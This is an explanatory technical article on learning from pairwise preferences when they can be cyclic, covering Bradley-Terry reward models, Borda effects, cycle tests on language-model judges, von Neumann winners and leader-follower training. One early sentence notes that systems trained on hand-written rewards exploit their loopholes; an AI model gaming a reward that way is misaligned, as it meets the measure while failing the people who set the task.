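# Preference learning without assuming transitivity: methods, guarantees and results

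## Preference cycles and what a reward model does with them

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning for inferring what people want from their choices between options. Its best-known use today is training language models. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model towards the kind of response people pick. Most such systems first turn the choices into one score per response. Scores rank the responses from high to low, so they cannot represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Groups can have such preferences, and researchers have developed methods that learn from comparisons without assuming that a score exists.

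People collect comparisons because it is hard to write a good reward by hand. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Hand-written rewards tend to have loopholes, which the trained system then exploits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern remedy to two research groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the objective from judgments such as "this behaviour is better than that one". The name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, came later.

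### Notation

Here x is a prompt, and y and y' are responses to it. A pairwise label records that one judge, shown both responses, preferred y. Judges disagree, so the basic quantity is P(y ≻ y'), the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers y to y' for the prompt x. P(y ≻ y') and P(y' ≻ y) sum to 1, and P(y ≻ y) is set to 1/2. The margin of y over y' is P(y ≻ y') − P(y' ≻ y), which is positive when judges are more likely to prefer y.

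A policy π gives a distribution over responses for each prompt, and π(y|x) is the probability of the response y. A language model is a policy. Training usually starts from a fixed reference policy, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from it:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses y drawn from π

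It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely produce.

### Three consistent judges and a cyclic majority

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses and three equally likely judges. Each judge has a complete and consistent ranking:

- Judge 1 ranks C first, then A, then B.
- Judge 2 ranks B first, then C, then A.
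- Judge 3 ranks A first, then B, then C.

Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B. Judges 2 and 3 prefer B to C. Judges 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each of these contests ends two to one, so P(A ≻ B) = P(B ≻ C) = P(C ≻ A) = 2/3, with a margin of 1/3 each time. This is a preference cycle, and nobody in the example has made a mistake. (Whether single individuals also have cyclic preferences is an old question in psychology, and the example does not depend on the answer.)

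A single annotator would produce the same cycle by applying three standards that ranked A, B and C as the three judges do. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is not given to the model that learns from it. This includes the annotator's identity and the standard of judgment. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, pools comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a model trained on the pool is not given the standard used for each comparison.

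### The standard pipeline

The usual way from labels to a trained policy has two steps. The first fits a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives each response one score. To connect scores with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give an even chance, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Only gaps matter, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The model is much older than machine learning. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate the playing strength of tournament competitors, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalized it in 1952. Fitting it means choosing r to minimize the logistic loss, a sum over all labels in which y⁺ is the response the judge preferred and y⁻ the other one:

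loss(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The second step trains the policy to earn a high score without straying too far from the reference policy:

maximize over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here the average is over prompts and over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π_ref. The penalty is included partly because a reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was fitted to. If π could be any distribution, the optimum would have the closed form π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). When β is small, a slight difference in score shifts a lot of probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy from the labels without fitting a separate reward model, but its loss is derived from the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

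### When no score can match the data

No set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit the three judges' preferences exactly. To get P(A ≻ B) = 2/3, the score of A must exceed the score of B by log 2, about 0.69. B must exceed C by the same amount, and C must exceed A by the same amount. These three gaps would add up to 3 log 2, but they must sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once.

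When comparisons link all the responses in a finite set, an exact Bradley-Terry score exists if and only if the log odds of each pair, log[P(y ≻ y') / P(y' ≻ y)], sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) includes a proof of this result.

This condition is much stricter than the absence of cycles. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.6. The majority ranking is transitive, but a Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two probabilities must predict about 0.69 for the third. Fang and colleagues note that n options have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, while the Bradley-Terry model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 100 responses, that is 4,950 probabilities and 99 parameters. A poor Bradley-Terry fit is therefore not by itself evidence of a cycle.

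In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a score fits the preferences exactly if, for each prompt, one process draws the winning response and another independently draws the losing one. A response's score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the first process to its probability under the second. Writing the winner by editing the loser breaks this independence, which they treat as a warning sign.

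According to the same paper, when no exact score exists, minimizing the logistic loss picks the Bradley-Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes the effect as a systematic pull towards the best transitive approximation. For the three judges, with all pairs compared equally often, this approximation gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 1/2 for every pair, just as it would for a population with no opinion, even though each pair has a clear majority.

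More data does not remove the error that remains when a Bradley-Terry model cannot match the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues tested this on a synthetic problem with 16 items, training the same small neural network once on data that a Bradley-Terry model could match and once on data altered so that none could. As the number of labels rose from 128 to 131,072, the error between the scores in the altered setting and the predicted best fit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the pairwise probabilities fell only from 0.10 to 0.066, compared with 0.028 in the unaltered setting. This small experiment on purpose-built data confirms the mechanism but does not show how large the leftover error is in real preference data.

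### The fit ranks responses by Borda score

There is a sharper description of what the best fit does. Fix a prompt, and let D be the distribution from which the developer draws the responses to compare, both members of a pair independently. The Borda score of a response is its average chance of beating a response drawn from D:

Borda(y) = E_z[P(y ≻ z)], where E_z averages over z drawn from D

The Borda score is named after the voting rule of Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores when it has unlimited data and can set each response's fitted score freely.

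The proof is short. In this idealized setting the loss is

L(r) = −(average over y and z drawn from D of P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)))

Its derivative with respect to the score of a single response y is

D(y) · E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)]

At a minimum this is zero. So for every response that D can produce,

E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = Borda(y)

The fitted model reproduces each response's average win rate, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. With the fitted scores held fixed, the function f(t) = E_z[σ(t − r(z))] is strictly increasing in t, and the equation above can be written as f(r(y)) = Borda(y). One response therefore has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

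Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. They trace the central equation to Zermelo's paper and credit the theorem in roughly its present form to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the theorem to RLHF. They add a small penalty on large scores because the loss may otherwise have no minimum. If one response wins every comparison, raising its score always improves the fit.

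Borda scores and majorities can disagree even without a cycle. Suppose three of five judges rank A above B above C, and the other two rank B above C above A. A beats each of the others three to two, which makes it a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority comparison. But if the three responses are sampled equally often, the reward model ranks B first, with a Borda score of 0.63 to A's 0.57, because B beats C unanimously. Whether that is a fault depends on what one wants. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over ones with narrower majority support, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards blandness. Many developers keep only the majority winner for each pair before fitting, in which case the ranking follows the number of pairwise contests won, which is the Copeland rule.

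### The ranking depends on which responses were sampled

The role of D in the definition is harder to defend. The table gives the Borda scores of A, B and C for different shares of the three responses in the sampled data, with the opinions of the cycle's three judges held fixed.

| Sampled shares of A, B, C | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
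| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | three-way tie |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.458 | 0.542 | C |
| 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0.542 | 0.500 | 0.458 | A |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.458 | 0.542 | 0.500 | B |

The reward model gives the highest score to the response that beats whichever one the sampler overproduces. In the third row, the fitted scores are about 0.17 for A, 0 for B and −0.17 for C, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability 0.58, although only one judge in three prefers A to C. Policy training then magnifies the error. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that produces the responses in the same shares as in that row, the optimal policy produces A about 93% of the time and C about 0.1% of the time.

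Munos and colleagues prove the general result that whenever the Bradley-Terry model cannot match the preferences exactly, some other sampling distribution over the same responses yields different score gaps. If the model can match them, the gaps are the same for every distribution that covers those responses. They note that this matters in practice because developers often repeat the whole procedure, collecting new comparisons from the newly trained policy. Each round then changes D, so the previous reward model becomes outdated even if no judge has changed their mind.

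A language model also roughly doubles the share of B when it returns two paraphrases of B and one each of A and C. Language models often produce near-duplicates, and Halpern and colleagues report that Procaccia and colleagues proved standard reward learning is sensitive to them. The proposed repair gives less weight to responses that have many others close to them, which requires somebody to decide when two responses count as close.

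Real reward models do not meet the theorem's conditions. They are trained on few comparisons per prompt, and a single neural network scores every response, so changing one response's score changes others too. The resulting ranking can be worse than Borda's. When each score can be set independently, a response that every judge prefers to another always gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues cite a result by Ge and colleagues that a reward model linear in fixed features can put such a pair in the wrong order. The result proves that these cases exist but does not estimate how common they are.

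### Comparisons as a game

A different way to use the same probabilities comes from game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors, so a player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who notices. An opponent can't exploit a player who chooses at random, picking each option a third of the time. When both players do this, neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players may randomize.

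Preferences define such a game directly. Each player chooses a response, and the first player's payoff is the margin of their response over the other's. For the three judges, this is rock-paper-scissors with stakes of 1/3, and its equilibrium again mixes A, B and C equally. This mix is called the von Neumann winner. Munos and colleagues let the players choose whole policies, with P(π ≻ π') as the chance that a response from π beats one from π', averaged over prompts. The payoffs in this game don't depend on scores or on D, so given accurate estimates of the three pairwise probabilities, every row of the table above leads to the same equal mix.

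## Checking whether preference data contain cycles that matter

A developer should have a reason to switch from a reward model to the game, because a reward model needs one score per response, while the game needs a good estimate for every pair. Cycles are easy to find in a set of labels, but it is harder to tell which ones reflect the judges' preferences and which come from how the developer collected the labels.

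### Counting cyclic triples

Researchers usually count cyclic triples, which are preference cycles among three responses to one prompt. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that when there are no ties, every longer cycle contains a cyclic triple, so longer cycles need no separate search. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, the result between A and C creates a cyclic triple either way. If C beats A, the triple is A, B and C, and if A beats C, it is A, C and D. They also prove that, without ties, the responses can be given scores that agree with every majority verdict if and only if there is no cycle.

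A judge who tosses a coin for every pair produces cycles in only a quarter of triples on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cyclic. A cycle rate of 12% is therefore about half the rate expected by chance.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, measured how often three language models violated transitivity when judging long answers to questions. Each model picked the better of two answers three times per pair, and the majority verdict counted. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if two verdicts already form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so that the third verdict determines whether transitivity is violated. If the percentages are shares of testable triples, a judge choosing at random would have a violation rate of 50%, rather than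 the 25% expected across all triples. They report neither the number of triples nor a noise baseline, so it is hard to say how much of each rate reflects real intransitivity rather than noise.

### Order of presentation and ties

Suppose a judge always picks the answer it reads first, and the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A. It picks A, then B, then C. These choices form a cycle even though the judge has no preference between the answers.

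Jahan and colleagues separately tested the effect of answer order by swapping the two answers. Agreement with human labels rose by 0.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and fell by 1.7 for Llama-4 and 2.0 for Gemini-2.5. The models rank the same way by violation rate. This is consistent with order effects causing some of the cycles, but three models are too few to settle it.

The standard control is to show every pair in both orders and combine the results, and the method of combining them matters a lot. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, computed intransitivity rates on MT-Bench, a set of 160 prompts with six responses each. Each cell in the table gives the rate for judges that wrote an explanation before the verdict, followed by the rate for judges that gave the verdict directly.

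| How the judge's output becomes a preference | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a winner in each order, then combine the two verdicts | 2.6%, 2.2% | 23.4%, 21.8% |
| Average the judge's probabilities over both orders, then pick a winner | 0.7%, 0.3% | 4.0%, 2.3% |
| Score each response alone, then compare how often one score exceeds the other | 0.6%, 0.2% | 0.1%, 0.0% |

Llama-3.1-8B drops from 23.4% to 4.0% with the same responses and prompts. Part of the drop comes from ties. If the winner changes with the order, combining the two verdicts gives a tie. Wang and colleagues count a violation whenever A beats B, B beats or ties with C, and A fails to beat C. A triple where A beats B and the other two pairs tie therefore counts as intransitive, although it contains no preference cycle. A developer who wants to know about cycles should count ties separately.

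Forcing a choice can also introduce cycles. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four language models pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style, for instance in how assertive they sounded. They asked the models which response followed the instructions better. The right answer was a tie, but the models declared one in only 2% to 7% of pairs. When the models scored each response separately, the two scores were equal in 85% to 93% of cases. If tone decides one close pair and length decides the next, a cycle can easily follow, and it would be weak evidence of which responses are better.

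### What noise alone would give

Cycles also appear by chance when there are few labels. Suppose again that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a true probability of 0.6, so the true preferences contain no cycle. With one label per pair, the labels still form a cycle 24% of the time. With 25 labels per pair, the majorities form one 13% of the time, and it takes about 100 labels per pair to reduce this to 2%.

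One test is to fit a transitive model to the data, simulate many datasets from it with the same number of labels per pair, and check whether the real data contain more violations of transitivity than the simulated ones. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ran this kind of test on the choices of seven openly downloadable language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which city is larger, which isotope has the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit. The last task comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars.

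They measured how far the data violate strong stochastic transitivity instead of counting cycles. For three items ranked i, j, k by Borda score, this condition requires P(i ≻ k) to be at least the larger of P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k). They averaged the shortfall over all triples. The condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. For example, if P(i ≻ j) and P(j ≻ k) are both 0.7 and P(i ≻ k) is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.1 but there is no cycle. Any model in which a bigger score gap means a higher chance of winning predicts no shortfall, apart from noise. For the noise baseline, they fitted the best non-decreasing curve from Borda gaps to win probabilities and simulated 1,000 datasets from it.

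The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for every model on every task, even when Chawla and colleagues held the prompt wording and presentation order fixed. Some of the violations were cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

However, the size of the effect varied enormously. The typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine task and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. An excess of 0.0002 is too small to matter in practice, whatever its p-value. It may also be an artifact of the baseline, which uses Borda gaps in place of true score gaps. Chawla and colleagues justify this approximation only for scores that are close together.

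### Human annotators

All these rates describe language models. There is much less evidence about people judging model outputs, and Wang and colleagues note the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

The way developers collect human labels explains part of the gap. Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million human comparisons but give no cycle rate for them. Their largest source, SHP-2, infers preferences from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, counting a later comment as preferred to an earlier one if it has a higher vote score. Labels made this way can't contain a cycle, because they all follow the vote score. MT-Bench has human verdicts on several responses to the same prompt, but only 3,355 verdicts for 1,814 pairs, or fewer than two per pair. With so few verdicts per pair, the noise calculated above would hide any moderate rate of true cycles.

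Existing "cyclic" test sets are useful for testing whether a model can represent a cycle, but they don't show how often cycles occur naturally. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes four such sets of 216 to 363 instances from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The procedure looks for three or more responses that form a cycle when different pairs are judged by different criteria, and labels them accordingly.

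### Splitting margins into scores and a cyclic remainder

A count treats a cycle with margins of 0.01 like one with margins of 0.5. The Hodge decomposition, which takes its name from the mathematician William Hodge, measures size instead. Write m(A,B) for the margin of A over B, and look for scores s whose differences come as close as possible to the margins:

minimize over s: Σ [m(i,j) − (s(i) − s(j))]², summed over all pairs

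When every pair has equal weight, the solution is simple. The score of each response is the sum of its margins against the others, divided by the number of responses n. Whatever the score differences fail to explain is the cyclic remainder. With three responses, the remainder is the same number c for each step around the loop:

c = [m(A,B) + m(B,C) + m(C,A)] / 3

The table shows the calculations for two cases. The transitive one is the earlier example with three probabilities of 0.6, so every margin is 0.2 in size. Its scores are 0.133 for A, 0 for B and −0.133 for C.

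| Case | Pairing | Margin | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | A over B | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| | B over C | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| | C over A | −0.200 | −0.267 | 0.067 |
| Cyclic | A over B | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| | B over C | 0.300 | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| | C over A | 0.200 | −0.100 | 0.300 |

The transitive case also has a remainder, but it is too small to reverse the gap of 0.267 between A and C. In the cyclic case, the remainder of 0.3 is larger than every score difference that points the other way. The sum of the squared remainders is 11% of the sum of the squared margins in the transitive case and 93% in the cyclic case.

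*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), by Rahul Singh and Ori Davidov, draws the same distinction between a cyclic component in the numbers and intransitivity in who beats whom. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), Singh and Davidov point out that when a test rejects the score model, the cyclic component is not zero, but the preferences are intransitive only if that component dominates. With four or more responses, the cyclic component is a sum of loops like the one above, and different sets of loops can produce the same sum. Singh and Davidov therefore look for a minimal, interpretable combination.

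The decomposition of margins can leave a remainder even when preferences contain no cycles. For example, a Bradley-Terry model with scores of 2, 1 and 0 leaves a remainder of 0.054, because margins can't grow beyond 1 as scores spread out. Applying the decomposition to log odds removes this problem, since the remainder is then zero exactly when a Bradley-Terry model fits. But log odds are infinite for any pair in which one response won every comparison.

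Noise can also produce a large cyclic share. For n responses, scores account for only n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 dimensions in a table of margins. If the margins are independent random noise of equal size, the cyclic share averages (n − 2)/n, which is 96% for 50 responses. One therefore cannot interpret a large cyclic share without comparing it with the share in simulated transitive data.

### Predicting pairs that the model has not seen

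If the remainder reflects stable preferences, a model that can represent it should predict new labels better than a score model does. The developer should hold out whole pairs for this test, because otherwise a model could do well by memorizing each pair's win rate from the training labels without learning any structure.

Chawla and colleagues did this for the seven language models. Their cyclic model is a mixture of K orderings, each with its own Bradley-Terry scores r_k, a weight w_k and a probability α_k of choosing at random:

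P(i ≻ j) = Σ_k w_k · [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) · σ(r_k(i) − r_k(j))]

A mixture of transitive orderings can itself be intransitive, just as three judges with consistent rankings can produce a cyclic majority. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orderings predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering. The gains were largest for half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent for jokes and city populations.

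This is decent evidence that one ordering is too few for some models on some tasks. It is weaker evidence for cycles, since a mixture can also fit transitive probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model gets wrong. A mixture also doesn't explain every violation. Gemma 4 31B had an excess shortfall of 0.033 on the Moral Machine task, yet the fitted mixture gave all its weight to one ordering. And several orderings need not mean several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. City populations have a correct ranking, so a training method that preserved this inconsistency would preserve an error.

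### Do cycles become inevitable with more responses?

A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, far more than anyone could test. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens as the number of responses n grows. Suppose at least three labellers each draw a complete ranking at random, with all n! rankings equally likely. Then

probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

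where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding cycles altogether thus shrinks exponentially.

The result concerns whether at least one cycle exists, not what share of triples are cyclic. With three labellers, a given triple is cyclic with probability 1/18, or 5.6%. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so on average between six and seven are cyclic, even though more than 94% of triples have no cycle.

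Uniformly random rankings also imply that a correct answer and gibberish have the same chance of coming first. Liu and colleagues call the assumption strong and often unrealistic, and extend the theorem to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ. A labeller picks a top response with probability proportional to its weight, then repeatedly picks the next from those that remain in the same way. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds however many responses there are.

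This is more general, but it weakens the case against reward models. Under the Luce model, a randomly drawn labeller prefers i to j with probability λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j)), which is a Bradley-Terry model with scores log λ. The population therefore has no cycles, and the cycles in the theorem come from taking majorities over a small, fixed panel. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, they disappear if the panel is large enough. Some populations do have cycles, such as the three judges, but the theorem does not show that such populations are common.

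Even a real cycle may be harmless. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three of four responses form a cycle, but the fourth beats each of them with probabilities of 0.51 to 0.53. If the developer samples all four equally often, the fourth also has the highest Borda score (0.515, against 0.505 for the runner-up), so an ideal reward model ranks it first.

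## Choosing a target when no option beats all others

A cycle does little harm when some response outside it beats every response in it. Choosing a target is harder when every response loses to some other. Several reasonable definitions of "best" can then give different answers on the same data, so a developer has to choose a definition before training.

### Four definitions on one matrix

Suppose judges compare four responses to one prompt. Each table entry is the probability that they prefer the row response to the column response.

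| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three beat D, although A and B do so only narrowly. The main definitions of a winner are these:

- A Condorcet winner is a response y with P(y ≻ z) > 1/2 for every other response z.
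- A Copeland winner is a response that wins the largest number of contests, where winning means P(y ≻ z) > 1/2.
- A Borda winner is a response with the highest Borda score, here against an opponent equally likely to be any of the other three.
- A von Neumann winner is a set of weights w, none negative and summing to 1, with Σ_i w_i · m(i,j) ≥ 0 for every response j. Here m(i,j) is again the margin of i over j.

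*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposed the von Neumann winner for dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. The idea is older. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with introducing it to voting theory and Fishburn with developing it systematically.

The next table applies the definitions to the matrix. Its last column gives each response's chance of beating its strongest opponent, which matters for a later target.

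| Response | Contests won | Borda score | Von Neumann weight | Lowest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.450 | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| B | 2 | 0.550 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| C | 2 | 0.683 | 1/6 | 0.30 |
| D | 0 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.05 |

There is no Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule leaves a three-way tie. C is the clear Borda winner, mostly because it beats D by a wide margin. But a developer who always returned C would lose 70% of comparisons to a rival who always returned B. The von Neumann winner gives C the lowest probability of the three responses in the cycle. (The Borda scores here leave out a response's even contest with itself, which the first section counted. Including it would pull all four scores towards 1/2 without changing their order.)

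### Computing the von Neumann winner

For a three-cycle there is a simple rule: weight each member by the margin of the contest it is not in. To see why, look for weights that leave A, B and C all exactly even against the mix. Against A, the mix loses ground through B and gains it through C, and the two effects must cancel:

w_C · m(C,A) = w_B · m(A,B)

The same condition for B is

w_A · m(A,B) = w_C · m(B,C)

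Together they give w_A : w_B : w_C = m(B,C) : m(C,A) : m(A,B). The margins are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2, so the weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. *Topologically robust zero-sum games and Pfaffian orientation* (2018) states the general principle that non-negative weights are an optimal strategy if they bring every option's payoff to zero.

D is outside the cycle, so it needs a separate check. The average margins of the mix are:

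- against A: 1/2 · (−0.2) + 1/6 · 0.6 = 0
- against B: 1/3 · 0.2 + 1/6 · (−0.4) = 0
- against C: 1/3 · (−0.6) + 1/2 · 0.4 = 0
- against D: 1/3 · 0.1 + 1/2 · 0.1 + 1/6 · 0.9 = 0.233

The mix therefore ties with A, B and C and beats D about 62% of the time. It is the only von Neumann winner because any mix that included D would lose to it on average, and without D the two equations above allow only these weights.

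Strangely, this rule can reduce an option's share when judges prefer it more strongly. If judges came to prefer C to A with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8, C's share would fall from 1/6 to 1/7. The change makes C more attractive to the opponent, and the best protection against C is to play B more often.

With more options, or when it is unclear which ones belong in the mix, a linear program finds the weights:

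maximize v over w and v, subject to

- Σ_i w_i · m(i,j) ≥ v for every option j
- Σ_i w_i = 1, and w_i ≥ 0 for every option i

The best v is always 0, because neither player has an advantage in a symmetric game. If a solver returns a nonzero v, the margins probably contain a mistake, such as an m(i,j) that is not the negative of m(j,i).

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* (2025) also uses linear programming, then ranks the options by weight, from largest to smallest. On the four-option matrix this would give B, A, C, D, which would be an odd ranking to act on because A beats B head to head. With more options, all those with zero weight would tie for last place.

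### When the answer is a single response

An equilibrium does not always require mixing. A player with a pure strategy always picks the same response. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses tie, an equilibrium in pure strategies exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that the only equilibrium is then for both players to always pick that winner.

An equilibrium strategy never loses on average to any response. If one response y beats every other, a player who sometimes picks something else loses on average to an opponent who always picks y, so the only equilibrium strategy is to always pick y. Conversely, if an equilibrium strategy always picks the same response, that response has at least an even chance against every other, and if there are no ties, it beats them all.

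The no-ties assumption matters because ties can create extra equilibria. If the matrix is changed so that D ties with A, B and C, always picking D is an equilibrium because D never loses. But D is not a Condorcet winner, since it doesn't beat any of the others. The old mix of A, B and C is still an equilibrium, and so is any blend of that mix with D. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that an odd number of labellers rules out ties.

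They also show that when a fixed panel of labellers ranks n responses under the Luce model from the previous section, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists tends to zero as n grows. For three labellers, it shrinks roughly like 1/√n. Like their theorem on cycles, this result is about small panels.

### How the targets compare in search-ranking data

Dudík and colleagues checked how often the definitions disagree, using 136 ranking functions from MSLR, a Microsoft dataset for web search. They used simulated clicks from a user looking for general information on a broad topic to estimate how often each function would beat each of the others. They then drew over a million smaller preference matrices from these estimates.

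Condorcet winners quickly became rarer as the matrices grew. The von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the matrices, and in the great majority it included all of them. It gave weight to at most five options, most often one or three, and to five in fewer than 0.03% of cases.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, shows that when the optimal strategy is unique, it puts positive probability on an odd number of options. He also shows that in some kinds of random game, such as those whose margins are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the set the strategy uses. With three options, the strategy therefore mixes all three a quarter of the time, which is also the share of triples that are cyclic when a coin toss decides each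 comparison. With 20 options, it mixes more than five about 97% of the time.

The search rankers are very different, which suggests that their preferences are mostly ordered, with small cycles near the top. This is encouraging if the worry is that a von Neumann winner would spread its probability over mediocre options. But the clicks were simulated, and the million matrices all come from a single table of 136 rankers, so they provide much less evidence than a million independent cases would. The data also don't include responses from language models.

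These targets can disagree. Dudík and colleagues construct a matrix of five options in which the von Neumann winner mixes the first three equally, while the fourth wins the most contests (three of its four) and has the highest Borda score. The fourth option loses to the first 75% of the time, but to the mix only about 52% of the time.

### A leader and a follower

Some applications need the same answer every time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the simultaneous game with one in which the players take turns. The name refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader gives a response, and a follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without penalties for moving away from a reference policy, the leader solves

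maximize over y: the minimum over y' of P(y ≻ y')

In the game of the previous sections, the opponent may know the player's probabilities but not which response the player will draw. Here the follower sees the actual response, so the leader gains nothing by randomizing. On the four-option matrix, the leader picks B, whose worst result is a 40% chance of beating A. The follower answers A with C, B with A, C with B, and D with C.

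Pásztor and colleagues analyse a population of three groups of unequal size, which have the same cyclic rankings as the three judges. If each group holds less than half the population, the leader picks the largest group's favourite. As above, the Nash solution weights each response by the margin of the contest between the other two.

The follower is the more original part of the proposal. Suppose the three groups are equally large and a user keeps asking for new responses until their favourite appears. Independent draws from the equal mix produce it within three tries 70% of the time, while the follower always does because it moves around the cycle. On the four-option matrix, a user who wants C would get it within three draws from the von Neumann winner only 42% of the time, while the leader and follower would go from B to A to C. Neither method would ever show D, even to a user who wanted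 it. The comparison also slightly overstates the follower's advantage, since a system that avoided repeating itself would do equally well with three responses.

In the experiments, one small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, plays both roles, acting as the follower when prompted to improve the previous answer. It was trained with a preference model fitted to HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. The leader's responses won 50% of comparisons with those of a model trained towards the Nash policy, and 61% with those of a model trained on a reward. The follower's revisions won 59% and 66% against the same two models. When the Nash-trained model was asked to improve its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of comparisons with its first attempts, so a second attempt is not enough without the leader-follower training.

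A larger test started from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower. A model trained with DPO from the same starting point reached 33.4%. Without the adjustment, the DPO model had a higher win rate than the follower, 40.2% against 34.5%. The follower also scored lower than the leader on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check (61.9% against 71.7%). The starting model showed a similar drop when it revised its own answers, so the two-step prompt may be part of the cause.

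### A chain of revisions

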